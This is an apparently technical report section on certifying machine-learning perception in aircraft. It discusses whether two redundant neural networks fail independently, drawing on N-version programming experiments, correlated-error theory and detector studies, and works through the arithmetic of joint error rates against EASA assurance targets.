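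This argument is convincing for perception, where a monitor has to detect what the network detects. It is much less convincing for control, where an altitude limit is simpler than the pilot or program it restrains. Researchers have continued to recommend runtime monitoring and fallback mechanisms that behave predictably, as in *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (Vidal Franco and Neophytides, 2026).

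Conventional software can still help with parts of the perception task. Tracking software combines detections from successive images, so it can keep tracking an aircraft that the network misses in a single image. But if the training data contained too few white gliders against cloud, the network may miss the same glider in every image, and the tracking software would have no detections to combine.

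Fenn and colleagues discuss a method from self-driving cars that has the same gap. The software enlarges the box the network draws around each object, by an amount calculated to ensure the whole object fits inside. This can correct a badly placed box, but it doesn't help when the network misses an object, because there is no box to enlarge.

Another method replaces an uncertain value with the worst plausible one. This works for tyre friction, because a driver can always brake early. For traffic, the worst plausible case is that another aircraft is on a collision course, and an autonomous aircraft that always assumed this would take evasive action constantly.

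A different sensor would provide a better check. Many aircraft carry transponders that report their position by radio, so a conventional receiver could check the network's output for those aircraft. But for aircraft without transponders, such as some gliders, the network would again be the only member of its failure set, and a camera is most useful for detecting these aircraft. Radar could cover some of them, but a small aircraft may not be able to carry the extra weight or supply the power.

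A manufacturer without such a sensor can restrict the detector to giving advice while the pilot keeps looking outside. Even then, an unnoticed error is Hazardous when another aircraft is on a collision course, so the network needs level B unless something independent protects against its misses. The pilot's lookout cannot count as that protection, because the hazard assessment already assumes that pilots stay as alert as they were without the detector. The only other component that could check the whole sky is a second trained model.

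## Two learned channels and the question of independence

A second network can perform the same task as the first, such as searching the sky or looking for a runway. The rules for assigning levels seem to favour this design, because two independent members at level D can cover a Major failure condition and two at level C can cover a Hazardous one. A manufacturer could then do without a conventional channel, provided the two networks rarely make the same mistake.

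### The runway sign classifier

Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues built a system of this kind in *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023). It finds and identifies airport signs in images from a forward-facing camera while the aircraft taxis. The system needs level D as an aid to a pilot who keeps looking outside, and the team had already built that version with one network. The 2023 version needs level C because it is meant to warn the crew, or brake automatically, when the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without clearance. Fully autonomous taxiing would need level B or A, and the team left it for later.

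To reach level C, they added a second network and a program that compares the two outputs. Both networks stayed at level D.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which finds and classifies signs in one pass | Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then classifies them |
| Layers in the main image-processing part | 19 | 50 |
| Software tools | MATLAB | Python and PyTorch |
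| Source of images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |

Different people developed the two networks. The requirements also call for different electronic hardware, but the team tested the networks only as models, before any installation on aircraft computers.

The comparison program passes on the first network's answer if both networks name the same sign and draw similar enough boxes around it. Similarity is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and it averaged 0.66 on the test images. Dmitriev and colleagues set the threshold at 0.32 to keep the output available more than 95% of the time, so two boxes of equal size pass if they share just under half their area. This is loose, though a sign's identity matters more than its exact position. A greater weakness is that the team chose the threshold for availability and did not report how many wrong answers it lets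 through.

They then checked 23 software objectives that apply at level C but not at level D. They met 14 directly, covered 4 by testing the models instead of the final code, and used the architecture to justify the other 5. Those 5 include tracing the network's design back to requirements and measuring how thoroughly tests cover it. Both are difficult for any trained model, so the argument depends on the second network where evidence about the first is weakest.

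All the images came from simulators. They cover three airports, four kinds of weather and distances of 10 to 16 metres. One table lists 552 images, of which 48 show snow. The two networks learned from separate sets of images, but both sets follow the same list of conditions, which includes dawn, morning, afternoon and dusk but not night. If an airline used the system at night, both networks would be processing images from a condition missing from their training.

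*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites the classifier as a demonstration that machine learning can fit conventional assurance up to level C. The classifier shows how an applicant could organise the evidence. But Dmitriev and colleagues measured how often the networks agree, not how often they are both wrong at once, and two networks that make the same mistake also agree. If both miss a holding position sign, the comparison program has nothing to compare and the crew gets no warning.

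### Whether EASA would accept the classifier

Issue 02 of EASA's *Concept Paper* appeared a few months after the classifier. It allows supervised models up to assurance level C, which is sufficient here. The difficulty is that it bans reducing assurance levels inside an ML constituent.

Both networks detect signs, so the obvious choice is to put them in one constituent. Both would then need level C, which the classifier as built would not meet. If the team put them in separate constituents, level D would be acceptable for each network only under the narrow reading of the ban.

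The simplest remedy would be to develop both networks to level C. The second network would then not be used to justify a reduction in level, so the team could cite it as extra protection against gaps in the first network's learning assurance. Either way, someone would have to show that the second network catches the first one's errors.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers faced the question of independence long before they used neural networks. The Airbus A310 controlled its slats and flaps with two different programs and disconnected the system if their outputs differed. Advocates of such designs assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

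In 1984, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, as reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was accepted. All 27 programs then ran the same million random tests, and the experimenters compared each program's 241 results per test with those of a reference program.

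Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, and on two tests eight programs failed at once. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from the University of California failed on every one of those tests, so it would have been useless as a backup for the first.

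About half the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for these mistakes.

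The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other programs and did not mean that multiple versions were worthless. Supporters of the method still objected, and the two researchers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described their work inaccurately.

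*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. The 48 programs that passed the entry tests came from several companies' models and used three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, against 115 expected. Of the 146 pairs written in different languages in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same tests. This casts doubt on the sign classifier's requirements, which count different programming languages as a safeguard.

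Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues combined three programs by majority vote, the average number of failures in a million tests fell from 387 to 131.

### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee explained the pattern in 1985 without assuming that the teams influence each other. Their theory, as summarised in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026), is that some inputs are hard for everyone.

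Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a newly developed version fails on input *x*. Two separately developed versions then both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the probability that the versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice the versions fail together more often than that.

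Suppose a low sun affects 1% of approaches and makes any runway network fail half the time, while in other conditions such networks fail in 1 approach in 200. Each network is then wrong in about 1% of approaches overall. Two networks are wrong together in about 1 approach in 400, compared with 1 in 10,000 if their failures were independent, and nearly all of these joint failures involve a low sun. This can happen even if the developers shared no data, code or mistaken ideas.

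Littlewood and Miller later extended the theory to versions developed by different methods. Their model replaces the variance with the covariance of the two difficulties, which measures whether the inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. If the inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the two channels can fail together less often than if they were independent. The practical question is which differences between two networks change the inputs on which they tend to fail.

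### What networks share

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, varied the differences between networks separately. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and objects in tiny photographs, then measured the correlation between the two networks' errors. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means both networks fail on exactly the same images.

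| What the two networks have in common | Letters | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Training images, architecture and method of setting initial weights | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Training images only | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Architecture and method of setting initial weights | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| None of these | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Separate training images reduced the correlation, though the networks also became less accurate. The other two differences had little effect. Even in the last row, the networks were not fully separate, because each learned from half of the same collection, with the same kind of images and labels.

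The architectures in that experiment differed by only one layer. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) compared seven object detectors, some of them very different, in a driving simulator. One detector alone made errors on about 19% of objects, counting both misses and false detections. Two detectors from the YOLO family typically both made errors on about 15%, and the best pair of dissimilar detectors both did so on about 7%. These figures imply correlations of roughly 0.7 for the similar pair and 0.2 for the dissimilar one, so a substantial change of architecture can make errors much less correlated.

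Adding a second camera 30 centimetres away, with the same detector, reduced the shared errors from 19% to just over 15%. Adding a different detector to the original camera reduced them to just under 10%. A second camera of the same kind therefore seems a poor substitute for a different detector, at least when the two cameras are in almost the same place.

No architecture can recover information that the sensor did not record. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) tested ten models on hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light for each pixel. Of the pixels that at least one model got wrong, 30% were misclassified by at least seven of the ten. In one run, all ten models failed on the same 1,779 pixels, and 83% of those wrong answers confused one particular class with another. The paper attributes the confusion to the recorded spectra. A pair of runway networks would have the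 same problem if glare hid the runway's edges in the image.

None of these studies isolates the effect of labels, but shared labels could easily give both networks the same error, which comparing their outputs would not reveal. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a runway detector whose developers sent images to outside companies with precise instructions for marking runway edges. If two teams used the same instructions, and those instructions wrongly counted a paved area before the start of the runway as part of it, both networks would learn to put the runway in the same wrong place.

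Better networks may also share a larger proportion of their errors. The errors of the four strongest models in *Ten Architectures, One Error* overlapped more than those of the average pair, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found stronger correlation among more accurate language models. Eckhardt and Lee's theory makes this plausible, since improvements tend to remove the easy errors first. Changing supplier may not help much. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), which tested classifiers that read language models' internal signals, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation only from 0.42 to 0.38. The two language-model results are weaker evidence than the image studies because language models differ greatly from runway detectors.

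Cima and colleagues are more hopeful about inputs unlike the training data. They compare a group of networks to dissimilar versions of a program, and expect different models to behave differently on such inputs. Disagreement could therefore indicate that an image is unfamiliar. This would help with images outside the ODD, but not with ordinary images that both networks tend to get wrong.

### What correlation does to the error rate

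If each network is wrong with probability *p* and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong with probability

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* gives a realistic target: its runway detector is at level C and may fail in 1 approach in 10,000. Two independent networks that are each wrong in 1% of approaches would just meet that target. With a correlation of 0.3, the calculation becomes

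0.01² + 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0001 + 0.00297 ≈ 0.31%,

which is about 31 times the independent figure.

| Correlation | Both networks wrong | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1 time |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 11 times |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 31 times |
| 0.7 | 0.70% | 70 times |

When errors are rare, the second term dominates and the result is close to ρ*p*. A second network with a correlation of 0.3 therefore removes about two-thirds of the first network's errors, however accurate both become. To meet the target of 1 in 10,000, each network could be wrong in at most about 1 approach in 3,000. That is easier to achieve than the 1 in 10,000 required of a single network, but far harder than the 1 in 100 that would be enough if the networks were independent.

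The result also bears on option 2, which replaces one item with two at the next level down. If errors were ten times as common at the lower level, the two items could share at most one error in ten for the pair to be as reliable as the single item. With a correlation of 0.3 and an error rate of 1%, they share almost one in three.

The formula can overestimate the danger, because two networks that are both wrong may give different answers. If one places the runway too far left and the other too far right, a comparison program will detect the disagreement. But if both networks miss the same sign, their outputs match and the program detects nothing. For the sign classifier, a missed holding position is the most dangerous error.

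### Evidence of uncorrelated errors

EASA addresses this problem in SA-01-9, its means of compliance on verification. Applicants who duplicate a function in independent items must take particular care that they get the improvement they expect. For example, EASA suggests checking that "items required to be independent have uncorrelated errors".

EASA offers that check as an example, and the applicant's obligation is to achieve the expected improvement. Applied literally, the check would rule out every pair of networks in the studies by Gottschalk and colleagues that had not been deliberately trained to disagree. An applicant could reasonably acknowledge that the errors are correlated, measure how often both networks are wrong, and show that this rate is low enough for the safety assessment.

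For runway guidance, the engineers would run both networks on the same recorded approaches, which neither team had used for training. They would count the approaches on which each network was dangerously wrong and those on which both were. They would need to get the true runway position from a survey and precise navigation data. If they used the labels from training instead, an error that both networks had learned from those labels would count as a correct answer.

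A single correlation for the whole ODD would not be enough, because two networks might share few errors in clear weather and nearly all of them under a low sun. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) offers a useful model for a finer analysis. It compares camera and lidar detectors (lidar measures distance with laser pulses) and relates each disagreement to the attributes of the object. For SA-01-9, engineers would have to do the same for errors on which the channels agree, because a comparison program cannot detect them.

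Tests can expose a strong correlation quickly. In 10,000 independent approaches, two networks with 1% error rates would be wrong together about once if their errors were independent and about 31 times if the correlation were 0.3. Showing that the correlation is low enough to ignore takes much longer, and Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that it requires about as much data as testing the pair as a single system. For a target of 1 in 10,000, their formula gives about 27,000 independent samples, while testing the pair directly takes about 30,000 with no joint errors. Direct testing is the better choice because it needs no assumption about correlation.

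Neither method is feasible for much rarer errors. Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion about conventional programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where software must be extremely reliable, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace experiments.

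The sign classifier still lacks the evidence SA-01-9 calls for. Dmitriev and colleagues could have started by counting joint errors on their simulated images, but a convincing case would also need real airports and signs in conditions neither team had chosen.

### Relying less on independence

A natural answer is to give the second network a different kind of sensor. Low sun can blind a camera while a radar still measures distance, so the two channels have difficulty in different conditions. Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors by showing networks the same three-dimensional digits from different directions. This reduced the correlation more than their other measures did, but the pair was still far from independent. The different views were only a crude substitute for a camera and a radar, so real sensors might do better.

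*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) agrees that the assumption that sensors are independent holds reasonably well for a single environmental problem such as glare. The assumption fails when software delays or freezes the data before the system combines them, or when bad weather affects a sensor that is already worn or out of position. A different sensor also has to be able to do the task. Radar, for example, may help find a runway but cannot read the letters painted on a sign.

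For the sign classifier, a conventional channel could compare the aircraft's satellite position with a map of holding positions. If that channel were assured to level C and could give the warning by itself, the argument would no longer depend on errors being uncorrelated. The navigation data would need to be accurate enough to show which side of the holding position the aircraft is on, and the map would need to be current.

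A regulator could also accept two networks but limit the credit to one level. Option 2 already gives only one level of credit, so the limit would mainly rule out the two-level reduction that option 1 allows for one network when the other is at the full level. This compromise is defensible for a Major condition if the applicant has measured the joint error rate. With a correlation of 0.3, the second network provides roughly a threefold improvement, which test data can plausibly confirm.

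For a Hazardous condition, the same credit is much harder to defend. Suppose two level C networks guide the pilot, each is dangerously wrong on 1 in 1,000 approaches, and each one-hour flight includes one approach. Even if the networks were independent, they would be wrong together ten times as often as the limit allows. With a correlation of 0.3, they would be wrong together about 3,000 times as often as it allows. To meet the limit at that correlation, each network could be wrong on only about 1 in 3 million approaches, so adding the second network would save very little work in developing the first.
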